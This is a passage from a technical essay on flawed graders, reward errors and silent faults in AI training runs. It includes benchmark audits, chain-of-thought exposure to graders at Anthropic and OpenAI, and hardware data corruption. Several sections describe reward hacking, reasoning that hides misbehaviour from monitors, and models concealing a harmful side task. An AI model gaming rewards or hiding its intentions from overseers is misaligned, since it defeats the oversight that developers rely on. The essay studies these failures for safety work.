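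The six checks would probably have missed most of the strict tests. Zhang and colleagues certified all but 2 of the 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks they tried, and those two failed because their verdicts changed between runs. They checked each task with the accepted fix, an empty fix and, usually, the accepted fix with a line missing. None of these was a correct solution written differently, so a test that required the original function name would still pass every check. To expose such a test, a team needs a correct solution from someone who has not seen the accepted fix. This is expensive, but repeated failures by a strong model suggest which tasks to start with.

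After the February audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited these tasks too and published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents reviewed them and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the whole set). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

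Only the flagged tasks got the deeper review, so the estimate leaves out any defects among the other 445. Reviewing a random sample of those would have taken comparatively little work. If 60 of them had all been sound, the rule of three would have put the upper limit on defects among the 445 at about 5%, or 22 tasks. The two reviews also disagreed most about lenient tests. The engineers chose these as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%, which suggests the automated methods may have missed some lenient tests.

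### Why persistent errors do not average out

Flawed graders clearly make scores unreliable. Whether they also damage the models that train on them depends on the kind of error.

Suppose first that a grader's errors are random, so that each verdict has a fixed chance of being wrong. A correct attempt then earns an average reward of 1 minus the false negative rate, and a wrong attempt earns the false positive rate. The difference between them is

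*J* = 1 − false negative rate − false positive rate

A grader that rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.5. Correct attempts still earn more reward than wrong ones on average, but the difference is half what a perfect grader would give. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows mathematically that a model trained with such a grader learns more slowly but usually reaches about the same final performance. If *J* is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. In the paper's experiments, false positives often did more damage than false negatives at the same *J*.

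Other experiments mostly had similar results. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on short programming tasks and added random errors to the rewards. Error rates of up to 20% lowered the final score by at most about 1 point, and 30% lowered it by about 2, though the data don't rule out larger losses. Tolerance varies between models. Gupta and Joshi report that one model coped well when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, while another collapsed at 30%.

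Real graders rarely make random errors. A weak set of tests accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors don't cancel out, just as consistent labelling errors don't. Suppose a grader accepts all right programs and 10% of wrong ones. If its errors are random, a particular wrong program is rewarded about 100 times in 1,000 attempts, while a right one is rewarded every time. The model can learn this difference, and more training makes it clearer. If the errors are persistent, one wrong program in ten is rewarded every time, so the model can't learn to tell it from a right one, however long it trains.

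The model can also shift towards writing the wrong programs that pass. The false positive rate might then climb from 10% towards 100%, and *J* would fall from 0.9 towards zero. Measuring *J* before training would not have revealed this risk.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how grader errors affect training. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task that a program can grade perfectly. They planted different errors in the grader used for training and tracked the models' real ability with the perfect one. Random errors delayed learning, and so did persistent false negatives. Even a grader that rejected every answer written in English only delayed it, because one model learned to answer in Chinese.

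Persistent false positives did more harm. A grader that accepted close but wrong answers was accepting almost everything by about step 50, and learning stalled. Other versions accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was a polite opening, the model added it to mostly correct working, and its accuracy levelled off. When it was the name of a programming language, the model began writing code and inventing its output. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy in these two cases as 64.3% and 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct grader.

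To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues averaged the advantage that each answer containing a trigger would have had with a correct grader. They call this average the trigger's *conditional advantage*. It is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the others, and negative if they tend to be worse. Common triggers with a negative value led to collapse, while those with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value mostly disappeared before doing any harm.

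The grader's overall error rate poorly predicted how good the models would end up. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up worse.

### The leaky-reward experiment

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, so their results may exaggerate the danger of ordinary ones. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used errors already in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Zhang preregistered the main analyses, writing them down before collecting the data.

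The experiment compared two versions of a model with 1.5 billion weights. Both trained for 400 steps on the same 250 exercises, and Zhang repeated the comparison with five random starting points. One version's rewards came from the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other's came from about 105 additional tests per exercise, which another project had generated. Zhang also used the additional tests to grade both versions on exercises they had not trained on.

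The version with the original, leaky tests earned 8.37 points more reward in training but was 0.20 points behind on the new exercises. The statistical upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the limit Zhang had set in advance. The gap was also below that limit in two other families of models with 1 to 1.3 billion weights.

Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the additional tests, and could confirm only 47.6% of them as wrong. Many of the others failed because the additional tests were faulty. A team that counts every disagreement between two sets of tests as a false positive may therefore overstate the number of false positives by about a factor of two.

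Training didn't seem to teach the model to exploit the leaks. False positives made up about 15% of the rewarded programs throughout training, and untrained copies of the models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. One likely reason is that each leak was specific to one exercise. A wrong program that passes one exercise is useless for the next, whereas an exploit such as a polite opening word would earn a reward on every task.

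This result is reassuring only for small models and short runs. Both versions improved by less than 3 points on the new MBPP exercises, so a loss of 0.75 points would have been at least a quarter of the gain. A larger model might also find leaks that a small one can't. Zhang makes no claim beyond the model sizes and run lengths tested.

Collapses also happen without planted errors. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model judge tended to approve any answer that opened with a certain kind of phrase. The model in training learned to exploit this, and 94% of its outputs became a single stock phrase. In another, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. These graders had a weakness that worked on many tasks and was easy to find by chance, which seems to matter more than how often the grader was wrong at the start.

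Some evidence from larger models suggests that better environments help. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, checked a public collection of training environments and found at least one quality problem in more than 60% of them. When they trained models of 2 to 27 billion weights on fewer than 30% of the environments, the gains from reinforcement learning were on average 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another. But they had also removed tasks that a strong model couldn't solve and added a penalty for repetitive behaviour, so better graders may explain only part of the improvement.

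In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for AI-generated websites. Checking and repairing the sites raised the share of tasks that an agent could complete from 48.6% to 94.8%, and agents trained on the repaired sites did better. Here too, the researchers changed more than the grader, because many of the original tasks were impossible.

Before training, a team can find many of the exercises whose tests accept wrong programs. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each exercise and flagged the exercises where a program passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. On the flagged exercises, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false positives.

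The team also has to repeat the measurement during training, because the model's answers change. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model judge working without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. They recommend measuring false positives and false negatives separately on the model's outputs, at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted grader's score alongside the reward. If the reward rises but the trusted score doesn't, the model is probably learning the mistakes of the grader that sets the reward.

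Using the trusted grader for some of the training helps too, but it may be needed for a large share of the steps. When Egashira and colleagues used theirs on every tenth step, the plateaus mostly turned into delays. They had to use it on every second step to prevent a collapse.

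## Changing what should not matter and watching the reward

Many teams have no trusted grader to compare with, because nobody can say what the right score for their tasks would be. Software testers have the same difficulty when they lack a *test oracle*, a way of knowing a program's correct output. They call this the *oracle problem*. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way around it. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, runs the program again and compares the two outputs.

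A tester can find bugs in a program that calculates shortest routes without knowing the true distances, which are hard to confirm on a large map. If all roads are two-way, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so the tester runs the program in both directions. If it returns 34 km one way and 31 km the other, it has a bug. Chen and colleagues give an example of a faulty program that keeps the latest distance it has calculated instead of the shortest. Its first answer looks plausible, but reversing the trip helps expose the error.

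*Metamorphic testing* checks any predictable relation between outputs. An *invariance test* checks the simplest relation, that the output stays the same. For example, showing a model judge the same two replies in the opposite order should not change which one wins. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) lists compilers, encryption programs and self-driving systems among the software that people have tested this way.

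If the output changes when it shouldn't, something is wrong with the program or with the tester's idea of what should stay the same. An unchanged output is weaker evidence because, as *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) points out, a program can satisfy every relation tested and still have faults. For example, a route finder that overstated every distance by 10% would still pass the swap test.

### Reasoning that the graders were not meant to see

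The most prominent recent failure of an invariance in AI training concerns the chain of thought. Suppose a model writes that it can't fix a bug and will fake the test result instead, then does so. A grader that sees only the code may reward the cheat, but developers can still read the reasoning to find out what happened. If the grader also reads the reasoning and penalises the stated plan to cheat, the model can raise its score either by not cheating or by not mentioning it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites five earlier studies in which training against a monitor made the reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

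Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both meant to keep the reasoning away from their graders. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that it still did not train on the chain of thought. Two months later, however, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that a technical error had let the reasoning influence the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. In all of these episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

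Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) disclosed a much larger error. Scoring code had been able to see the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

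OpenAI then found that it had made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses the company's account. During part of the training of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant, the language models that graded episodes could read the trained model's chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes.

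Exposing the reasoning to the scoring code doesn't always affect the score. A program that only checks whether a spreadsheet has the right total gives the same score whether or not it can read the reasoning. But Anthropic says the scoring code included preference models in some cases, and a model that judges the general quality of an attempt might well mark down a stated plan to cheat.

### How the errors stayed hidden

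Anthropic's larger error persisted through the training of three models. The Opus 4.6 system card of February 2026 mentions only the rare error, and Anthropic disclosed the larger one two months later. Redwood Research also counts an earlier incident in which graders saw Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this.

None of the usual signals would have shown that the grader was reading the model's reasoning, because a model can earn high rewards and improve at its tasks either way. Anthropic reviewed environments before training, but the review looked for exploitable rewards and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. The company had not measured how well this review worked.

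OpenAI found the problem in its own training by building a system that automatically detects such grading and running it on past training runs. Until then, outsiders had reason to believe OpenAI had avoided it. In its critique of Anthropic, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping training pressure off the chain of thought, partly because OpenAI's models so readily wrote down their intention to misbehave.

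The problem continued after Anthropic's disclosure. According to a news report carried by Webull, Anthropic estimated in its August 2026 risk report that reasoning had leaked into the reward in 2.7% of episodes for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic called this a lower bound, so the share may not have fallen since Mythos Preview. Its new controls are meant to keep the share below 0.1%.

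Redwood Research does not think that these errors made current models dangerous. It notes that Anthropic's safety case for Mythos Preview relied little on readable reasoning, so protecting that readability had not been a top priority. It worries that the same kind of mistake could corrupt a safety test that a company does rely on, and that such mistakes will become more likely as AI systems do more of the development work. Anthropic similarly wrote that the errors it found while developing Mythos Preview reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

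### Replacing only the reasoning

Redwood Research proposes an invariance test that could have found the exposure. In practice, it might go as follows:

1. Draw random episodes from the training records.
2. Make a copy of each, and replace the chain of thought without touching the task, the model's actions or its answer.
3. Score the original and the copy.
4. Score the unaltered originals a second time, to see how much the scores vary anyway.
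5. Check whether replacing the reasoning changes the score more often than scoring the same episode again does.

If the grader is an ordinary program that always gives the same score for the same input, the team can skip step 4, because a single changed score proves that the reasoning reached the grader. Most of the difficulty comes from language-model graders, whose scores vary from run to run.

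The team should put the replacement into the stored episode and run the whole scoring program on it. An engineer who edits only the text meant for the grader is assuming that the grader receives what it is supposed to, which is what the test should check. Running the whole program also covers indirect routes, such as another model summarising the episode, including the reasoning, for the grader.

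The result also depends on what replaces the reasoning. Swapping one dull piece of reasoning for another may not change the score, even if the grader reads every word. A planted admission, such as "I'll fake this result because nobody will check", is more likely to change it. Deleting the reasoning is riskier, because a program may fail on the missing field regardless of what the reasoning said.

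A team can also test for exposure directly by searching the grader's inputs for the text of the reasoning. This takes little work and can detect exposure even if it had no effect on scores, but it could miss a summary or paraphrase. The invariance test instead measures influence. It can show that the reasoning did not affect an exposed grader's scores, at least for the replacements tried.

Redwood Research estimates that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, using either this test or a manual review of a random sample. It estimates that a process to catch faulty environments fairly reliably before training would take a couple of person-weeks. These are outsiders' guesses, and they imagine many groups writing environments in parallel with nobody responsible for checking them all. The 2.7% figure for later models suggests that the job may be harder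 than these estimates imply, although some of those models' training may have happened before the new controls. Developers can also redesign the pipeline so that graders never receive the reasoning, as a later section explains.

### How many comparisons the test needs

Suppose a language model passes or fails each episode, and its verdict changes 3% of the time when it scores the same episode twice. To test whether it also responds to the reasoning, the team makes two sets of comparisons, called *arms*. In one arm it scores each unaltered episode twice. In the other it scores each episode once as it was and once with the reasoning replaced. The number of comparisons needed in each arm is roughly

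*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is the rate of disagreement in the first arm and *p*₂ the rate in the second. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the reasoning has no effect, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the assumed size. That chance is the test's *power*.

If replacing the reasoning raises the disagreement from 3% to 4%, each arm needs about 5,300 comparisons. The team should then see about 159 disagreements in the first arm and 212 in the second. The difference of 53 is 2.8 times the typical random variation of about 19, so the test will usually detect it. Smaller effects are far more expensive to find:

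| Extra disagreement caused by the reasoning | Comparisons needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 110 |
| 1 point | 5,300 |
| 0.1 points | 460,000 |
| 0.01 points | 46 million |

Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes roughly a hundred times as many comparisons, because random variation in a measured rate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

The team can use fewer pairs of scores by looking at the direction of the changes. If the grader ignores the reasoning, altered copies should lose a pass about as often as they gain one. With 3% disagreement, that means 1.5% each way. If a planted admission makes an extra 1% of the copies lose their pass, the split becomes 2.5% down and 1.5% up. The team can detect that imbalance with the same power using about 3,100 pairs of scores, and it no longer needs the other arm.

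Testing each environment separately can help even more. Suppose graders see the reasoning in 8% of episodes, and replacing it changes an extra tenth of their verdicts. Across all episodes, this adds only 0.8 points of disagreement, which takes about 8,000 comparisons per arm to detect. Within an affected environment, it adds 10 points, so about 110 comparisons per arm are enough, and the team also learns which environment to repair. A test with a 5% false alarm rate will flag roughly one sound environment in twenty, so the team should repeat the test on any environment it flags.

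### Whether the exposure did harm

OpenAI investigated whether its mistake had made the reasoning less informative and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. According to Redwood Research, the company made two main arguments, the first being that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. A grader that saw the reasoning agreed with one that didn't about as often as two graders that didn't see it, and whose prompts differed slightly, agreed with each other.

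The second argument used a score from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) for, roughly, how well another model can detect a given behaviour by reading the reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found the score unaffected, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

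These results make a large effect unlikely, and the reviewer at Redwood Research wrote that the results removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused. Both tests could still miss a rare but important effect. The reviewer suggests that two graders without access to the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because of their prompts, so the comparison could not rule out an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning.

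The reviewer imagines that in 0.1% of the episodes scored by the affected grader, the model mentions in its reasoning that it wants power for itself, and that the grader lowers the score only in those episodes. During training, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while keeping it. The rest of its reasoning would look the same, so the monitorability score wouldn't change.

Such episodes would be 1.5% × 0.1% of the total, or 15 in a million. The review gives the product as 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. The larger number is correct for another of its scenarios, in which the reasoning shifts 1% of the scores. The error matters because the reviewer then argues that even this small fraction of OpenAI's training might exceed the amount used in nearly all published research on the subject. If the run processed ten trillion fragments of text, as the reviewer guesses, the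 corrected fraction is 150 million fragments instead of 1.5 billion. This weakens the argument, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it fails, because the company keeps the scale of its training secret.

Comparing ordinary episodes would be a poor way to look for this effect. With 3% background disagreement, detecting an extra 0.1 points takes the 460,000 comparisons per arm listed in the table. A team that suspects the grader reacts to a particular statement can instead plant that statement in every altered copy. If the grader fails even half of the copies in which the model admits to wanting power, a few dozen comparisons will be enough to detect it. The team can then estimate separately how often the model writes such statements. This method works only for statements that somebody has thought to try.

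The average size of the effect on the score can also mislead. The reviewer assumes that the pressure on the reasoning is proportional to its influence on the reward, which is reasonable for simple training methods. This assumption fails when training uses the advantage formula from the previous section, which divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts at a task succeed and earn 1 point, except that the grader takes 0.1 points off one attempt because of its reasoning. That attempt's advantage is about −2.6, the same as if the grader had taken off the whole point. On tasks that the model nearly always solves, a small penalty for some kinds of reasoning could therefore have a strong effect.

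OpenAI also ran experiments to find out how much grading of a model's reasoning it takes to change that reasoning. All but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any released model did. Redwood Research finds this convincing for the properties OpenAI studied, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but notes that rare admissions of bad goals might change faster. The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed such admissions at perhaps 3%. Even if it did, the model's reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do damage. The main loss would be evidence about the model's goals, and later models trained on its outputs could inherit the problem.

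How reassuring this is depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. Its staff told the reviewer that the power-seeking scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer considers OpenAI's account reasonable if the undisclosed facts tend to support it, but not at all convincing if OpenAI chose its evidence to persuade.

### What Anthropic's tests leave open

Anthropic doesn't know whether its larger error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

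In a test reported in the Anthropic system card for Opus 4.6, testers told models to carry out a harmful side task alongside their main task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 referred to the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, but Opus 4.6 did so only 26% of the time. This drop looks suspicious in hindsight because Opus 4.6 was one of the models affected by the 8% error.

The drop could have other causes. Opus 4.6 is a more capable model, and the test included an instruction to avoid suspicion, so it may have followed that instruction better. Anthropic suggested that training on reasoning written by earlier models might explain why its newer models did not reliably mention side tasks. Some of those earlier models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. To separate these explanations, Anthropic would have to retrain the model without the error, which would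 be very expensive.

The card also describes an invariance test on the model's reasoning. A model could in principle hide information in its choice of words or punctuation, and paraphrasing would destroy most of that information. Anthropic took 11,000 of the model's solutions to mathematical problems, had another model paraphrase the reasoning, and trained one copy of the Opus 4.6 base model on the original text and another on the paraphrases. The two copies did about equally well on a mathematics competition, so the model probably wasn't relying on a hidden code for this kind of task. The test cannot detect a thought that the model left out of its written reasoning, because the paraphrase leaves it out too.

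### Other ways the reasoning can stop being informative

Reasoning may become misleading even if graders never see it. Yan and Hewitt tested whether a flawed reward for the answer alone can cause this. They trained three models on three tasks, rewarding one version of each model for doing what the task asked and another for something different. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the flawed reward favoured answers that exceeded it. In a coding task, the flawed reward favoured programs that passed some but not all of the tests.

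The models trained on flawed rewards gave answers that exploited the flaw 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the other models. A monitor that read the prompt and the reasoning flagged only 18% of those answers, even though no grader had scored the reasoning. Some models reasoned carefully about staying within the word limit and then wrote up to three times as much.

These rewards contradicted the instructions more directly than most real grading errors would, and a monitor that also saw the answers could have counted the words. But the result fits other evidence. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, also found that reasoning can become obscure without any training pressure on it. Redwood Research has published a guess that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's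 do, and that the accidental exposure is not the main reason.

Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to tell the model what the reward seems to favour. They had a language model study attempts from across training and their rewards, then describe what earned a high score. When they put this description in the prompt during training, the models began to mention the real target in their reasoning, and monitorability rose by 24 or 42 points out of 100, depending on the measure. The description could also help developers directly, since a summary such as "longer than the limit scores higher" would expose a faulty grader before anyone read a chain of thought.

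## Catching silent errors in the training run

Even with sound data and graders, a training program can compute the wrong updates. A *silent error* is a fault in the program or hardware that neither stops the run nor visibly disturbs its usual metrics. Most teams watch the loss, the accuracy on held-out examples and the *gradient norm*, which measures the overall size of the gradient.

The loss and gradient norm often fail to reveal silent errors because nobody knows what their values would have been in a correct run. If a fault makes the loss 2% too high, the curve still falls. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied faulty chips at ByteDance. In one experiment, they changed a tenth of the values in a model's calculations by 1% or 10%. The loss moved by less than 5% at first, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. In another, they planted faults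 in training runs. Watching the loss caught 16% of the faults and watching the gradient norm caught 17%, on average more than 100 steps late.

Silent errors can originate in almost any part of the training system. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 88 silent errors with known causes. About a third were in users' own code and another third in the shared libraries that training programs rely on. The rest were mostly in mathematical routines, hardware and compilers. Most of the 88 came from public bug reports, so these shares are a rough guide at best.

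### The BLOOM fault

Hugging Face and its partners trained BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion weights, in 2022. The run took three and a half months on 384 GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations. The model was too big for one GPU, so the program split each large layer among a group of them, which is called *tensor parallelism*. Each GPU in a group also kept a full copy of the small LayerNorm layers, which rescale the signals between the large layers and hold under 1% of the weights. These copies started identical and should have received identical updates.

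The fault was in *gradient clipping*. When the gradient's norm exceeds a limit, the program scales the whole gradient down until its norm equals the limit, so that one unusual batch can't change the weights too much. With a limit of 1 and a norm of 4, for example, it multiplies every number in the gradient by a quarter. According to Jiang and colleagues, BLOOM's program clipped the LayerNorm gradients only on the first GPU in each group. In the example, the first GPU would use a quarter of the gradient and the others would use all of it. Their copies of the LayerNorm weights would differ slightly after that step, and further clipping would increase the difference.

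The run didn't crash, because nothing compared the GPUs' copies of each LayerNorm layer. The loss stayed normal, probably because the other weights on each GPU adapted to that GPU's copy. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* cites the loss graph as evidence of a relatively smooth run. But the loss measured the model as it was spread across the GPUs, and anyone who used BLOOM afterwards would need a merged version with one copy of each LayerNorm layer.

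The developers found the fault after 10 days, while investigating a different error. According to the more detailed of the paper's two accounts, they then needed nine days to merge the copies and limit the damage. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the fault in a small model, merging raised the loss on test text by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000. The faulty code came from the DeepSpeed library, whose change log *bf16+pipeline parallelism* lists "Also clip all tp rank parameters", which seems to be the repair.

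### Learning invariants from runs that worked

An *invariant* is a relation that must hold at every step of a correct training run. The BLOOM fault broke a simple one. Let *w*ᵢ(*t*) be the value of a parameter *w* on GPU *i* after step *t*. For any two GPUs *i* and *j* in the same group,

if each GPU keeps a full copy of *w*, then *w*ᵢ(*t*) = *w*ⱼ(*t*) for every *t*

The difference between the copies must be zero, whereas the loss has no known correct value. This check works only for layers that the program doesn't split, because the GPUs are supposed to hold different parts of the layers it does split.

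Writing such rules by hand would take a lot of work, and training libraries change constantly. Jiang and colleagues built a tool, TrainCheck, that infers them from programs people believe to be correct, such as the official examples that come with a library:

1. TrainCheck runs the examples and records which functions the program calls and how the weights change, along with the step and the GPU. It stores a hash of each block of weights to save space.
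2. It fits templates to these records. One template says that two values are always equal, another that one event always happens during another, and another that certain functions always run in a fixed order.
3. For each candidate relation, it gathers the cases where the relation held and the cases where it failed, then looks for a condition that separates them. If it can't find one, it discards the relation.
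4. In a new run, it records only what the chosen invariants need and reports any violation.

The third step makes it possible to learn the BLOOM invariant. In the example run, "parameters on different GPUs are equal" failed 38 times for every time it held, because most of the layers were split. A tool that kept only relations that usually hold would have discarded it. TrainCheck learned from a run on just two GPUs that the relation always held for parameters the library had labelled as unsplit. When the researchers reproduced the fault, clipping first took effect at the second training step and TrainCheck reported a violation at the third. A difference of 0.00000001 in one value is enough to trigger a report.

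Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real errors they had reproduced. It caught 18, each within one step of the fault taking effect. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient norm caught only two, both in models that had stopped learning entirely. In one of the two errors TrainCheck missed, a program miscounted the total number of steps and stopped too early. Its calculations were correct until then, and TrainCheck does not track ordinary numbers such as a step count. In the other, a fault corrupted the model while the program was saving it, in temporary variables that TrainCheck does not record.

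TrainCheck's 90% detection rate is not a reliable estimate for all silent errors, because the researchers chose errors that they could explain and reproduce, and left out poor design choices such as a badly chosen learning rate. They also picked example programs to suit each library. When they drew five tutorials at random instead, the detection rate on the 18 errors fell to 76%. One of these errors involved a type of model that only 1 of 15 DeepSpeed tutorials used, and TrainCheck can't learn a rule about a feature that its examples never use.

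On 63 programs with no known bugs, the false alarm rate stayed below 2% when TrainCheck learned from five or six examples, and below 5% when it learned from two or three. Users may still have many violations to read through. In one real case, TrainCheck reported 100, of which 48 were irrelevant, including 26 reports that the program never called a function its model didn't need. But 33 of the others pointed to the same missing update, which made the cause fairly easy to see. Checking 100 invariants usually slowed training by less than 2%, though tiny models took up to 1.6 times as long.

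DeepSpeed, the library behind the BLOOM fault, has since had other errors that rules of this kind could describe. Its *Fix bf16 gradient norm divergence with ZeRO stage 0* lists two. The program divided the gradients by 65,536 to undo a multiplication that had never been done. It also failed to reset the gradients between steps, so old ones piled up. Resetting gradients before computing new ones is a standard rule. One of the 20 test errors broke this rule, and TrainCheck caught it.

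### Chips that compute wrongly

A correct program can also produce wrong results if it runs on a faulty chip. When the chip doesn't report an error, this is called *silent data corruption*. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the same matrix multiplication about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU at ByteDance. The right answer was about −8.6 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

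Silent corruption is rare for any one chip but fairly regular in a large cluster. Zheng and colleagues cite reports from three companies. Google sees an incident every one to two weeks in its clusters of TPUs, its own AI chips. Meta had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours while training on 16,000 GPUs and attributed 1.4% of these failures to silent corruption, or about one incident every eight days. ByteDance recorded 6,096 "implicit errors" in three months, but that label may cover many faults other than silent corruption.

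The study by Lei and colleagues gives a better figure for ByteDance. Their detection system, AEGIS, confirmed 18 incidents on 13 GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training. For a run on 10,000 GPUs, that is also about one incident every eight days. Only three of the 18 caused a noticeable failure, such as the loss becoming NaN (not a number). Companies that rely on visible failures to detect these errors may therefore be undercounting them.

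Testing chips on delivery catches only some faults. Zheng and colleagues found that a quarter of ByteDance's confirmed cases appeared in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared about a year into use. Many faults also depend on the operation and the numbers involved, so a GPU can pass a general stress test and still fail on a particular model. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs.

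The two ByteDance papers disagree about whether memory can cause silent errors. Zheng and colleagues rule it out because error-correcting codes protect it, but Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a single flipped bit in GPU memory that error correction had not caught.

### Replaying a step on other hardware

An error in the product of two large matrices is hard to see by looking at the result. Engineers can test a GPU by running the same training step on another GPU and comparing the results. If the program is deterministic, two healthy GPUs must produce results that match to the last bit, so a mismatch means that at least one is faulty. A match doesn't rule out a fault, because the fault may not have occurred during that step.

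Most training programs are not deterministic, because computers round their sums and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. In a large cluster, a broken network card can change the order in which GPUs add their gradients. Zheng and colleagues therefore fixed the random seeds, the calculation routines and the order of communication during normal training as well as replay. This changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

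The SDCHunter system starts when engineers notice something odd, such as a jump in the loss. It divides the cluster into two halves, runs both from the last saved version of the model on the same data, and compares hashes of the results that pass between stages. When the hashes from a group of GPUs differ from those of its counterparts, the engineers remove that group and resume training, usually within an hour. SDCHunter then replays the step on the suspect group and a healthy one, compares the results layer by layer, and traces the first difference to a particular GPU.

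The first phase checks hashes at only a few points because checking more would be too slow. Recording the result of every operation added 684% to the running time. Heavy recording can also hide the fault. It made two faulty GPUs go wrong less often, perhaps by changing the timing of their work.

| Method | ByteDance's confirmed faulty GPUs caught | Planted faults caught | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
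| Loss | 25%, together with gradient norm | 16% | None |
| Gradient norm | 25%, together with loss | 17% | None |
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% | Not tested | Run separately |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% | 3.9% |

The 100% figure covers only GPUs already confirmed as faulty, largely through this kind of replay, so it can't measure what replay misses. The 91% figure is more informative, but it comes from planted faults, which may be easier to catch than real ones.

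Some real faults are hard to reproduce. Among the GPUs confirmed to be faulty, the share of replays that went wrong ranged from all of them to about one in 100 million. By the rule of three, an engineer would need about 300 million clean replays to rule out a fault that rare with 95% confidence.

Replay can also catch software errors. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) describes a team that maintains its own version of a public training library and copied in outside changes 46 times in seven weeks. After each update, the team runs 50 deterministic steps and requires the loss, gradient norm and peak memory to match an earlier run exactly. If they don't match, the team looks for the change responsible. The loss is far more useful in this test than on a graph, because the team knows exactly what value to expect. But a match shows only that the new version behaves like the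 old one, so the test misses any bugs they share.

### Checking while training continues

SDCHunter starts only after a symptom appears, but most of the incidents Lei and colleagues found had none. AEGIS instead checks the calculations throughout the run, in two ways.

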